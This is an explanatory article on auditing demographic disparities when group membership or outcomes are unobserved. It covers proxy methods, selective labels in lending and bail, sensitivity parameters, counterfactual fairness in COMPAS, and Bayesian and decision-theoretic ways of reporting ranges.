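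Companies can sometimes obtain such a subset by asking users. As part of a legal settlement over housing advertisements, Meta agreed to build a system that uses a version of BISG to measure gaps in who sees the ads. Meta also began working with the polling company YouGov to ask users their race outside its own platforms.

The same paper uses the conditions to train new models. During training, the developer limits the linear estimate of the disparity and uses the labelled subset to require that both covariances have the right sign. An auditor has to work with existing decisions, for which the signs may turn out to be wrong, but a developer can reject any model that violates the conditions. A violation may still go undetected if the labelled subset is small.

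### Smoothness

Without a labelled subset, an analyst can make a different kind of assumption, that similar people live in similar circumstances. One might expect the racial mix of approved applicants who earn $50,000 to be close to that of approved applicants who earn $51,000. Kallus and colleagues call this a smoothness assumption. For demographic disparity, it can be written as

$$\big|P(A=\alpha\mid \hat Y=\hat y,Z=z)-P(A=\alpha\mid \hat Y=\hat y,Z=z')\big|\le d(z,z')$$

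One assumption is that, among people who received the same decision, a group's share differs between two proxy values by at most d, which is smaller when the values are closer together. The assumption-free bounds treat each proxy value separately, but this assumption links them. If the proxy is income, for example, the share of approvals that go to group a at one income limits the share that can go to a at nearby incomes.

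Two neighbourhoods with very different populations are not a natural place to assume smoothness, but they show how much depends on the limit:

| Largest difference allowed between the neighbourhoods | Range of the disparity |
|---|---|
| No limit | −15 to +55 |
| 70 points | −7 to +55 |
| 60 points | +15 to +54 |
| 55 points | +30 to +45 |
| 51.7 points | +39.5 |

With any limit below 51.7 points, no division of the approvals fits the known totals, so the data can show that a limit is too strict. They can't show that it is strict enough. Kallus and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can't be verified from the two datasets and has to rest on knowledge of the field. For example, a lender that applies a different rule above a certain income could suddenly change the racial mix of approved applicants.

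On the mortgage data, with income as the only proxy, Kallus and colleagues set the smoothness limit at the smallest value the data allowed. The resulting range is therefore the narrowest that the smoothness assumption could give with that proxy, and it still included roughly equal approval rates for White and Black applicants. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that the assumption narrowed the range "only slightly". In the neighbourhood example, the same choice would reduce a 70-point range to a single number, without any evidence that the strictest possible limit is the right one.

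### When the proxy's error rate is known

Auditors sometimes know how often a proxy is wrong. In the North Carolina tax records, for instance, labelling people as Black when their predicted probability of being Black was at least 50% missed 32% of Black taxpayers and wrongly included 9% of others. These error rates are easier to obtain than records that include both race and decisions, because they can come from a dataset without decisions.

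Error rates alone don't narrow the range, though. In the two-neighbourhood example, labelling everyone by neighbourhood puts 20 of the 100 members of each group in the wrong group. From this, an auditor can work out only how many members of each group live in each neighbourhood, so the disparity can still be anywhere from −15 to +55 points.

The auditor also needs an assumption about how labelling errors are related to the lender's decisions. If the lender approves wrongly labelled members of each group at the same rate as correctly labelled ones, the disparity is 41.7 points, the same as the linear estimate. If the two rates can differ by up to 5 points in each group, the disparity is between 36 and 47 points. The range widens to between 31 and 49 if they can differ by up to 10 points, and to between 20 and 53 if they can differ by up to 20. An auditor can report how large the difference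 would have to be to change the conclusion. Here, even a difference of 20 points in both groups would leave group a with the higher approval rate.

The tax records show why it is risky to assume no difference at all. Audit rates tended to rise with the predicted probability of being Black, among both Black and other taxpayers. The Black taxpayers whom the proxy missed therefore typically had lower audit rates, and a correction that treated them like other Black taxpayers would have exaggerated the gap.

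## Disparities that stay unidentified when group membership is known

A lender that records every applicant's group still doesn't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. The earlier examples of true positive rates assumed the auditor had this information, but a real loan file shows repayment only for loans the lender made. Similarly, courts don't learn whether a defendant held in jail would have missed a hearing if released. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give a medical example, in which a hospital learns whether a patient had a heart attack only if a doctor ordered a test. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

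### What a loan file identifies

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for loans, and the file records everyone's group.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 54 | 34 |
| Approved and defaulted | 6 | 6 |
| Refused, would have repaid | ? | ? |
| Refused, would have defaulted | ? | ? |
| Refused in total | 40 | 60 |

The lender approved 60% of group a and 40% of group b, so the demographic disparity is 20 points. Among approved applicants, 90% of group a (54 of 60) and 85% of group b (34 of 40) repaid. The file identifies both gaps.

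Knowing group membership doesn't identify the true positive rate disparity. If x of the 40 refused members of group a would have repaid, the group's true positive rate is 54/(54 + x), which falls from 100% when x is 0 to 57% when x is 40. For group b, up to 60 refused applicants might have repaid, so the rate is between 36% (34/94) and 100%. The disparity, a's rate minus b's, can therefore be anywhere from −43 points, if all 40 refused members of a and no refused members of b would have repaid, to +64 points, if all 60 refused members of b and no refused members of a would have repaid.

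The true negative rate, the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refused, is even less certain. It is between 0% and 87% in group a and between 0% and 91% in group b.

An auditor who reported only the two identified gaps would not show whether creditworthy applicants from the two groups had the same chance of a loan. That chance would be 75% in both groups if 18 of the refused applicants in group a and about 11 in group b would have repaid.

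The simplest way to get a single number is to assume that, in each group, refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones. Then 36 of those refused in a and 51 in b would have repaid, and the true positive rates are 60% and 40%. These equal the approval rates because the assumption implies that the lender's decisions were unrelated to who would repay. That is an odd assumption, since lenders try to approve people who will repay.

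### Limiting the difference between approved and refused applicants

The assumption becomes more plausible if the analyst makes it only for people with the same recorded characteristics, such as income and credit history. It still fails if the decision also depended on an unrecorded factor that helps predict repayment (an "unobserved confounder"), such as an applicant's answers in an interview.

Rambachan and colleagues let the analyst limit the effect of unobserved confounders instead of assuming there is none. For applicants with recorded characteristics x, let μ₁(x) be the default rate among those who got loans, π₀(x) the share who didn't, and δ(x) the amount by which the default rate of those who didn't would have been higher. The default rate for everyone with those characteristics is then

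$$\mu^*(x)=\mu_1(x)+\pi_0(x)\,\delta(x)$$

The file supplies every term on the right-hand side except δ(x). One way to bound δ(x) is to assume that, for some number Γ, people without loans would have defaulted at most Γ times as often as similar people with loans.

In the example, the default rate among approved applicants was 10% in group a and 15% in group b. Suppose that refused applicants in each group would have defaulted at least as often as approved ones, but no more than Γ times as often:

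| Largest ratio of default rates, Γ | True positive rate disparity |
|---|---|
| 1 | +20 |
| 2 | +15 to +23 |
| 3 | +9 to +26 |
| 4 | +1 to +29 |
| 5 | −9 to +33 |
| No assumption | −43 to +64 |

The range includes zero once Γ reaches about 4.1, which economists call the breakdown point. Anyone claiming that creditworthy applicants from both groups had the same chance of a loan would have to argue that refused members of group b would have defaulted more than four times as often as approved ones. That is possible if the lender has good information, and the claim is specific enough for people who know the lender to discuss.

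Data on a related outcome can also provide limits. Suppose that 30% of the refused applicants in group b defaulted on a credit card, and that 90% of approved applicants either defaulted on both the card and the loan or defaulted on neither. If the two outcomes match equally often among the refused applicants, they differ for 10% of them, so between 20% and 40% would have defaulted on the loan. Group b's true positive rate is then between 41% and 49%, instead of between 36% and 100%.

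Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications that Commonwealth Bank of Australia received between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third of the applications led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. The researchers trained a simple credit score on the funded loans and measured its mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome (1 for default and 0 for repayment).

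Among funded applications, the score's error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest, making it 24% higher for the poorer group. For all applications, the ranges of possible error for the two groups do not overlap until Γ reaches 1.69, so the gap could disappear only if people without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar people with loans.

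The result depends on the measure. The score ranked defaulters above non-defaulters with a concordance of 0.62 for the poorer group and 0.60 for the richer one. With Γ at only 1.25, the two groups' ranges for concordance overlap almost completely.

The study's numbers illustrate the method better than they describe a score that a bank would use, because a score that gave everyone a 2% risk would have an error of only about 0.02 on loans that default 2% of the time. The researchers also assumed that people without loans were at least as likely to default as similar people with loans. This is natural for applicants whom the bank refused. But some applicants turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor offered better terms, and they may have been safer borrowers.

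### Who would have died without the drug

Some programmes aim to help people who would otherwise come to harm. A hospital might want to know whether doctors give a drug equally often to Black and White patients who would die without it. The records show each patient's race and treatment, but nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have died untreated.

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) uses records from before the drug existed to estimate how many patients of each kind would die without it. Suppose the estimate is 90 of 100 patients, and doctors treated 50 of the 100. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed the drug, or 44% to 56%. This is the Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality again, with need for the drug in place of group membership.

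The method requires that people with the same recorded characteristics faced the same risk in both periods, and that the mix of characteristics among patients who would die without the drug didn't change. Byun and colleagues applied it to Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19, using a large national collection of patient records. New variants and vaccines make it harder to assume a stable risk for COVID-19 than for most diseases.

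Deaths were rare and treatment was more common, so without any limit on confounding, the data were consistent with doctors treating all of the patients who would have died without the drug, or none of them. Byun and colleagues therefore limited how much treatment could depend on unrecorded signs of need. They assumed that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who would survive without the drug were between 1/γ and γ times as likely to get it as those who would die.

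Under this assumption, among patients who would have died without the drug, Black patients were less likely to receive it than White patients for any γ up to 1.11, and less likely than Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21. For comparison, the researchers calculated that diabetes, a recorded risk factor, changed a patient's predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. They conclude that the disparities are real unless an unrecorded factor mattered more than diabetes did.

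The margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is thin, and several unrecorded factors together could easily outweigh diabetes. But the calculation behind the 1.11 limit allows the confounding to work in opposite directions for the two groups. When deaths are rare, the ranges for Black and White patients meet at 1.11 only if doctors were about 11% more likely to treat Black patients who would die than other, similar Black patients, and about 10% less likely to treat White patients who would die than other, similar White patients. If doctors favoured the sickest patients to the same degree in both groups, the disparity would remain even at much larger values of γ. The evidence for a gap between Black and White patients is therefore stronger than the thin margin suggests, provided that the risk estimates from before the drug are sound.

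### Random assignment to strict and lenient judges

Courts and lenders often divide cases among many decision-makers. If they assign cases randomly, each decision-maker gets a similar mix, and the records of lenient decision-makers contain outcomes that the records of strict ones lack.

Suppose the table of loan applications describes one strict loan officer, and the lender assigns applications to officers at random. A more lenient officer approves 95 of every 100 applicants from group a, of whom 76 repay, and 90 of every 100 from group b, of whom 54 repay. With many applications per officer, it follows that between 76 and 81 of every 100 applicants in a would repay, and between 54 and 64 in b. The strict officer approved 54 creditworthy applicants from a and 34 from b:

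| | Applicants who would repay, of 100 | Strict officer's true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group a | 76 to 81 | 67% to 71% |
| Group b | 54 to 64 | 53% to 63% |

The disparity is now between +4 and +18 points, instead of between −43 and +64. The calculation assumes that the choice of officer affects repayment only through the decision to approve, which would be false if, for example, one officer set higher interest rates. It doesn't require the two officers to agree about who is creditworthy.

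*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) applies this idea to New York City's bail judges. The city assigns judges to court shifts by rotation, so the choice of judge is close to random among defendants who go to the same court at about the same time. The data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Misconduct means that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again before the case ended.

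Judges released 76.7% of White defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. Comparing cases from the same court and time reduces the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 points. Part of that gap might reflect a difference in the risk of misconduct, which the records don't show for people in jail. The researchers wanted the gap between defendants with the same misconduct potential, so they defined

$$\Delta=(1-\mu)\,\Delta_0+\mu\,\Delta_1$$

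where Δ₀ is the gap in release rates (White minus Black) among people who would not commit misconduct if released, Δ₁ is the gap among people who would, and μ is the share of all defendants who would.

As in the lending example, the only missing number for each race is the average risk. The records include the number of defendants a judge released who then stayed out of trouble. Dividing that number by the number of the judge's defendants who would have stayed out of trouble if released gives the release rate among them. Random assignment makes each race's average risk the same for every judge.

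A judge who released everybody would reveal the average risk directly, but no judge did. The researchers therefore plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a curve for each race, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The choice of curve is an identifying assumption, because different curves can fit the observed judges equally well and then diverge. Arnold and colleagues report that their main finding holds for several kinds of curve. They also point out that an analyst who doesn't want to extrapolate can use the most lenient judges to calculate bounds, as in the loan officer example.

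By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of the 6.8-point disparity remain among defendants with the same misconduct potential. The other 2.6 points reflect Black defendants' higher average risk. An estimated 87% of judges had a disparity in their own decisions, and stricter judges tended to have larger ones.

Comparing people with the same misconduct potential takes that potential as given. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people, some of the difference in risk comes from policing, and the 4.2 points exclude the effect of that policing on release. The researchers acknowledge this and say they measure only the part of the disparity that arises in bail decisions.

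### Auditing an algorithm with judges' records

An algorithm is harder to audit than a judge, because it may recommend releasing people whom the judge detained. For each race, the auditor must know the share of defendants who would commit misconduct and the share who would both commit misconduct and be released by the algorithm. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) estimates both shares by extrapolating across the same judges.

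| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and algorithm recommends release | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Share of those who would commit misconduct whom the algorithm would release | 65% | 49% |

The last row is the second row divided by the first. The algorithm predicted misconduct from the current charge and criminal history, without using race. When the researchers set it to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did, it recommended release for White defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Between people with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 7.9 percentage points. Most of that gap came from the people in the last row of the table. Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, so an auditor who looked only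 at them might have concluded there was no disparity.

Selective labels made little difference in this case, as an estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower than the corrected one. This was partly luck and partly because judges released almost three-quarters of defendants, whereas the lender in the example refused half its applicants. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, used judge assignment to design algorithms that removed the disparity and also predicted misconduct more accurately.

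### Who would have benefited

A lender could fill the gap in its records by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This would cost money, but it would show how many of them repay. Some disparities would stay unidentified even with experiments of this kind.

An employment agency with few training places might want to give them to people who would find a job with training but not without it. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) calls these people responders. The agency's true positive rate is the share of responders to whom it offers a place, and a disparity exists if this share differs between groups. But each person's outcome can be observed only with training or only without it, so the agency can't observe who is a responder.

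A randomised trial measures how many people find jobs in each case. Suppose that in one type of applicant, 30% find a job without training and 50% with it. For 100 such people, the trial supplies the totals of this table but not its cells:

| | Job with training | No job with training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job without training | ? | ? | 30 |
| No job without training | ? | ? | 70 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

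The lower left cell contains the responders. The upper right cell contains people whom training would harm, for instance by taking up time in which they would have found a job. The number harmed could be anything from 0 to 30, and there are 20 more responders than people harmed. So between 20 and 50 of the 100 people are responders, and a larger trial would not narrow this range.

Kallus and Zhou prove that the agency's error rates are generally unidentified for this reason, even with data from a perfect trial. They also prove that the data identify the error rates if training never harms anyone. The share of responders within each type then equals that type's average gain from training, which the trial measures.

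To see how this works for a disparity, suppose each group has 100 people of a type to whom the agency offers training and 100 of a type to whom it doesn't. A trial that included everyone gave these results:

| | Found a job without training | Found a job with training |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, type offered training | 30% | 50% |
| Group a, type not offered training | 50% | 55% |
| Group b, type offered training | 30% | 45% |
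| Group b, type not offered training | 50% | 60% |

If training harms nobody, group a has 20 responders among those offered training and 5 among the others, so its true positive rate is 20 in 25, or 80%. In group b, the rate is 15 in 25, or 60%.

Kallus and Zhou relax the assumption by letting training harm up to a share B of each type of person. Each harmed person implies one more responder of the same type. The true positive rate is therefore highest if all the harm occurs among people offered training, and lowest if it all occurs among the others. For a single group, with gains τ₁ and τ₀ among people offered and not offered training, shares r₁ and r₀ of the group in each category, and largest possible shares harmed B₁ and B₀, the sharp bounds are

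$$\frac{\tau_1 r_1}{\tau_1 r_1+(\tau_0+B_0)\,r_0}\;\le\;\text{true positive rate}\;\le\;\frac{(\tau_1+B_1)\,r_1}{(\tau_1+B_1)\,r_1+\tau_0 r_0}$$

In the example, this gives:

| Largest share harmed in any type | Rate in a | Rate in b | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| 2% | 74% to 81% | 56% to 63% | +11 to +26 |
| 5% | 67% to 83% | 50% to 67% | 0 to +33 |
| No limit | 29% to 91% | 23% to 82% | −53 to +68 |

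The conclusion that the agency serves group a better holds only if the share of people harmed is below 5%. A share this small matters because the gains are also small. In group b, if training would harm 5% of the people not offered it, the number of responders among them would be 15 instead of 10.

If some type of person finds fewer jobs with training than without, the trial shows that training harms some of them, but it can't show that training harms nobody. The assumption that nobody is harmed is easier to believe of a cash grant than of a course that takes up several months.

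Kallus and Zhou tried their method on a French trial that randomly assigned about 7,950 job-seekers to a public counselling programme or a control group. The programme raised the share who found work by 2.3 percentage points. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to predict who would gain most, then imagined an agency that gave places to the people with the highest predicted gains.

The ranges for true positive rates were wide because there were so few responders. The researchers found little or no disparity by nationality or sex. Among people who would benefit, older people seemed less likely than younger ones to get a place, by as much as 10 percentage points. The model was also clearly more likely to rank a young person who would not benefit above an older person who would than to make the opposite mistake. But these conclusions depend on how many people the analyst assumes the programme harms.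 If it harmed 2.3% of people, there would be twice as many responders as if it harmed nobody.

### Counterfactual fairness

All the measures so far compare people in different groups. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares each person with an imagined version of the same person who belongs to another group. Let Ŷ with the subscript a₁ be the decision that a person would have received if their protected attribute had been a₁. An algorithm is counterfactually fair if, for everyone with recorded characteristics x and actual attribute a,

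$$P(\hat Y_{a_1}=y\mid x,a)=P(\hat Y_{a_0}=y\mid x,a)$$

for every decision y and every pair of attribute values. The change of attribute may also affect other things. If being Black made someone more likely to be arrested, the imagined version of a Black defendant might have a shorter criminal record.

Complete records of everyone's group, score and later behaviour may not show whether an algorithm is counterfactually fair. Suppose half of each group gets a high score, and half of each group has some unrecorded factor. If people with the factor get high scores in both groups and everyone else gets low scores, nobody's score would change if their group did. If people with the factor get high scores in group a but low scores in group b, and people without it get the reverse, everybody's score would change. The records could be identical in both cases, so an auditor couldn't use them to tell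 which is true.

An auditor who can run the algorithm can change the race recorded in a file and see whether the score changes. This shows whether the algorithm uses race directly, but not what else in the file would have been different if the person had been of another race. An agency can't run a trial to find out, because it can assign training places at random but not race.

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method for bounding counterfactual measures. It starts with a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables can influence which others. Part of the diagram comes from an algorithm that looks for patterns of statistical independence in the data, and part from the researchers' knowledge. A program then draws thousands of possible causal models that fit both the diagram and the records, calculates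 the measure in each, and reports the interval containing the middle 95% of the results.

This interval can leave out values that are compatible with the data. The Bayesian method gives every possible model a prior probability, then updates these probabilities using the data. But if two models imply the same records, no data can change their relative probability, so how much of the 95% comes from each depends on the prior. Rho and colleagues suggest using the lowest and highest results to approximate the full range of compatible values.

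### The COMPAS scores

COMPAS is a commercial algorithm that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as White defendants (45% against 23%). Rho and colleagues used ProPublica's data to study the probability of a score above 5. They divided the gap between groups into three parts:

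- A direct effect of the attribute on the score.
- An indirect effect through things that the attribute influences, such as prior convictions.
- A "spurious" effect from common causes of the attribute and the score, such as where someone was born.

These are their 95% intervals, in percentage points:

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (Black minus all others) | 0 | 0 | +23 to +28 | +25 |
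| Age (over 30 minus under 30) | +3 to +45 | −11 to −4 | −26 to +32 | −20 |
| Sex (men minus women) | 0 | −2 to +17 | −13 to +15 | +6 |

The direct effect of age is measured in the opposite direction from the other entries in its row. It is the effect of making people over 30 younger, so a positive number means that being younger raises the score.

The narrow interval for race gives almost no information about what would happen if a defendant's race were different. The diagram contains no path by which race influences the score, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by assumption. The whole observed gap of 25 points must therefore be spurious, and the interval of 23 to 28 points surrounds that gap. Rho and colleagues interpret the interval as the increase in a person's chance of a high score if that person had been Black. In their model, however, changing someone's race would not change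 their score, so COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race.

That conclusion depends on the diagram being correct. The paper's introductory example includes a path from race to criminal records, because judges may treat Black defendants more strictly. Adding such a path to the COMPAS diagram would allow an indirect effect and could widen the interval considerably. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another method of finding the diagram could produce a different one. They still regard the spurious effect as unfair, since an algorithm might infer where people live from other information and so disadvantage Black defendants.

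The results for age differ on the direction of the effect. The interval in the table implies that being over 30 directly lowers the score. Another interval in the paper, for making younger people older, runs from −24 points to just above zero. But the interval for the direct effect across defendants of all ages is 0 to +10 points, which suggests that being older raises the score if it has any effect. The paper also gives two different widths for the spurious effect of age, 42 and 58 points.

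For sex, the diagram again rules out a direct effect, and the intervals for the other two effects include zero. The intervals for Kusner's measure vary with criminal history. Being male would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points among women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, but lowered it by 2 to 41 percentage points among women charged with a felony who had more than two.

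## How to report and use a disparity that is not identified

After working out which disparities fit the data, an auditor has to decide what to publish, and someone else has to decide how to act on it. For the two-neighbourhood lender, the auditor could publish the full 70-point range, a narrower range, a single number or a probability distribution. Each can accurately describe the same records if the auditor states the assumptions behind it.

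### A ladder of assumptions

Successively stronger assumptions give these results for the lender:

| What the auditor assumes | Disparity, in points |
|---|---|
| Only that the two datasets are correct and comparable | −15 to +55 |
| Also, on average, the lender approves members of a at least as often as their neighbours in b | +15 to +55 |
| Also, within each group, approval tends to rise with the predicted probability of belonging to a | +15 to about +42 |
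| The lender approves neighbours from both groups equally often | +15 |
| The lender approves each group at the same rate in both neighbourhoods | about +42 |

The last two rows are alternatives, since their assumptions can't both be true of this lender. Publishing every row takes a few extra lines and lets readers stop at the last assumption they believe. Manski argues that people who disagree about strong assumptions can still agree on results based on weaker ones. The lender and its critics could both accept the first row, but they would start to disagree at the second, because accepting its assumption means conceding a gap of at least 15 points.

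An auditor who wants a headline number can publish one together with its assumption and a sensitivity analysis. For the weighting estimate this is easy, because the formula for its error gives

$$\delta_{DD}=15+0.64\,g$$

where g is the average lead, in points, of members of a over their neighbours in b. An auditor who publishes only the 15 is asking readers to take it on trust that g is zero. With the formula, readers can try their own values. A lead of 10 points for a would make the disparity about 21, and the disparity would disappear only if b led by an average of about 23 points.

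*Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) treats several assumptions at once. A breakdown frontier marks the combinations of assumptions at which a conclusion stops holding. In the example, the lender may treat neighbours differently in each neighbourhood, and the disparity stays positive if b's leads in the two neighbourhoods total less than about 47 points. If b's lead is 30 points in neighbourhood 1, it must therefore be at least about 17 points in neighbourhood 2 before the disparity stops being positive.

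### What a prior contributes

A Bayesian analyst uses the data to update a prior into a new probability distribution, the posterior. The analyst can report the posterior's average as a single estimate even when the disparity is not identified, but that estimate depends on the prior as well as the data.

Let φ stand for the observable distribution, which here consists of the approval rate and group shares in each neighbourhood. The prior has two parts, beliefs about φ and beliefs about the disparity δ for a given φ. By Bayes' rule,

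$$p(\varphi,\delta\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;p(\text{data}\mid\varphi)\;p(\varphi)\;p(\delta\mid\varphi)$$

The probability of the data depends only on φ, because lenders with the same φ but different disparities would be equally likely to produce any given set of records. The data therefore change the analyst's beliefs about φ but never the prior for the disparity given φ, p(δ | φ). As the sample grows, the analyst becomes certain of φ, and the posterior for the disparity approaches p(δ | φ) at that value. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes this limit as one in which the data locate only the range of possible disparities and the prior determines beliefs within it.

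If the analyst considers every disparity in the lender's range equally likely, the posterior average is the midpoint, 20 points. If the approval rates stayed the same, the average would be about 20 with either 200 applicants or 200 million. With unlimited data, a 95% credible interval (the middle 95% of the posterior) runs from about −13 to +53. This is narrower than the range, whereas a confidence interval extends slightly beyond it. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, showed that this difference holds generally.

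A uniform prior looks neutral, but there is more than one way to be uniform. The analyst could instead treat every possible number of approved members of b as equally likely in each neighbourhood, independently of the other. The average is still 20 points, but the rest of the posterior changes:

| Uniform prior over | Probability that a has the higher approval rate | Middle 95% of the posterior |
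|---|---|---|
| The disparity | 79% | −13 to +53 |
| Approved members of b in each neighbourhood | 91% | −7 to +47 |
| The same, for a lender with 100 copies of each neighbourhood | Over 99.9% | +17 to +23 |

In the last row, the posterior is narrow only because the prior treats the neighbourhoods as unrelated, so a high share for one group in some of them cancels a low share in others. But a lender that favours one group would probably do so in many neighbourhoods. An analyst who didn't notice this effect of the prior would report a disparity of 20 points, give or take 3, although the data are still consistent with anything from −15 to +55.

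Economists have found the same problem in practice. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), a paper on models that trace shocks through an economy, notes that in some applications much of the apparent information in the posterior came from the part of the prior that data can't revise. But that part had little influence in the paper's own analysis of oil supply shocks, because the data left only narrow ranges of possible values.

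Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, proposed a remedy in which the analyst keeps one prior for φ but uses a class of priors for the part that data can't revise, then reports the set of posterior averages. If the class includes every possible prior, the lender's posterior averages run from −15 to +55 when the sample is large. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that in large samples this set approaches the true range, provided that the range has no gaps, so the robust Bayesian agrees with the auditor who computed the bounds directly.

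An analyst can also put a prior on φ alone and make probability statements about the range, as Kline and Tamer (2016) did in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*. With 200 applicants, the probability that the lender's whole range lies above zero, and so that the data are enough to establish a positive disparity, is less than 1%. This is consistent with the 79% in the table, which is the probability that the disparity is positive and comes mostly from the prior. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026), a later version of the approach, also uses the posterior probability of an empty range as a warning that the assumptions are wrong.

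### The Bayesian's reply

Many Bayesians don't see the prior's lasting influence as a defect. The statistician Paul Gustafson holds that Bayesians have no conceptual reason to treat partially identified quantities differently from identified ones, since a proper prior always yields a proper posterior. *Bayesian Inference for Sequential Treatments under Latent Sequential Ignorability* (2016) adopts this position and, again following Gustafson, adds that the posterior's shape within the range can be informative, although it depends on the prior.

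The reply is persuasive because people know things about lenders that neither dataset contains. Few would consider a disparity of −15 as likely as one of +20, since −15 requires the lender to refuse every member of group a in neighbourhood 1. Using a prior is also more cautious than making an identifying assumption, which amounts to putting all the probability on one value. Suppose audits of mortgage lenders, whose records include race, suggest that the approval rate for members of a is about 5 points higher than for their neighbours, give or take 10. Using this as the prior in the formula above gives a disparity of about 18 points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 25. This is more useful than the full range, and readers can check the audits it relies on.

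The credible interval is only as reliable as the comparison with mortgage lenders, and more loan records from this lender would not fix a bad comparison. Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing the estimated range and the relevant part of the prior alongside the interval. That seems like the minimum for an audit, because its readers often have opposing interests and no reason to share the auditor's beliefs.

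Many analysts know something about a disparity but not enough to specify a full prior. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) argues that both a single prior and complete agnosticism can misrepresent what a researcher knows, and proposes methods in between. For example, suppose an auditor is at least 80% sure that the disparity lies between +15 and +42 but won't say more. The expected disparity is then between +9 and +44 points. The lower figure comes from putting 80% of the probability on +15 and the rest on −15, and the upper one from putting 80% on +42 and the rest on +55.

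### When a threshold lies inside the range

Some decisions depend only on a disparity's sign. The range for tax audits justified asking why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often, even though it did not show whether the ratio was closer to 3 or to 5.

A legal or policy threshold is harder to deal with. Under the American "80% rule", a rough test used mainly in employment, a selection process attracts scrutiny if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. According to He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, European law sets no such uniform number. If a regulator applied the rule to the lender, the verdict would depend on the estimator:

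| Estimator | Approval rate of a | Approval rate of b | b's rate as a share of a's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 80% | 65% | 81% |
| Threshold | 85% | 60% | 71% |
| Linear | 93% | 52% | 55% |

The lender passes under the first estimate and fails under the other two. Within the narrower range of +15 to +42, it passes only if the disparity is below about 16 points. A regulator could reasonably demand better data on that basis, but the range doesn't prove that the lender fails.

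Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between certifying a violation, when a false accusation is the worse error, and screening for one, when missing a violation is worse. Their tests deal with sampling error when group membership is known, but the distinction also applies to ranges. An auditor should certify a violation only if the whole range exceeds the tolerance, and should flag a lender for further investigation if any substantial part of the range does. With a tolerance of 10 points, the full range of −15 to +55 justifies only a flag, while the range of +15 to +42 justifies certification for anyone who accepts its assumptions.

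### A worked decision

Suppose the lender counts each point of disparity, in either direction, as a loss of 1 unit. It can keep its current approval model, or replace it with one that has no disparity, which adds a loss of 30 units. It can also accept a loss of 3 units to learn the current model's true disparity, and then replace the model only if the disparity exceeds 30 points in either direction.

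Manski describes three standard rules for such choices. The first minimises the average loss under a prior. The worst-case rule, also called maximin, picks the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. The minimax-regret rule looks at regret, which is the difference between an action's loss and the loss of the best action for the same disparity, and picks the action whose largest regret is smallest:

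$$\min_{c}\;\max_{\delta}\;\Big[L(c,\delta)-\min_{d}L(d,\delta)\Big]$$

Here L(c, δ) is the loss from action c when the disparity is δ. With the full range of −15 to +55 and a uniform prior, the three actions compare as follows:

| Action | Average loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 23.2 | 55 | 25 |
| Replace the model | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Measure, then decide | 21.8 | 33 | 3 |

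Keeping the model has its largest regret when the disparity is +55, because replacing it would have saved 25 units. The largest regret from replacing it is 30 units, which the lender would spend for no benefit if the disparity were zero. Measuring first never costs more than 3 units beyond the best choice, so it is the best option under the minimax-regret rule, and it is also best on average under the uniform prior. Under the worst-case rule, the lender would replace the model, because that rule depends only on the case where the disparity is very large, and measuring first would then waste 3 units.

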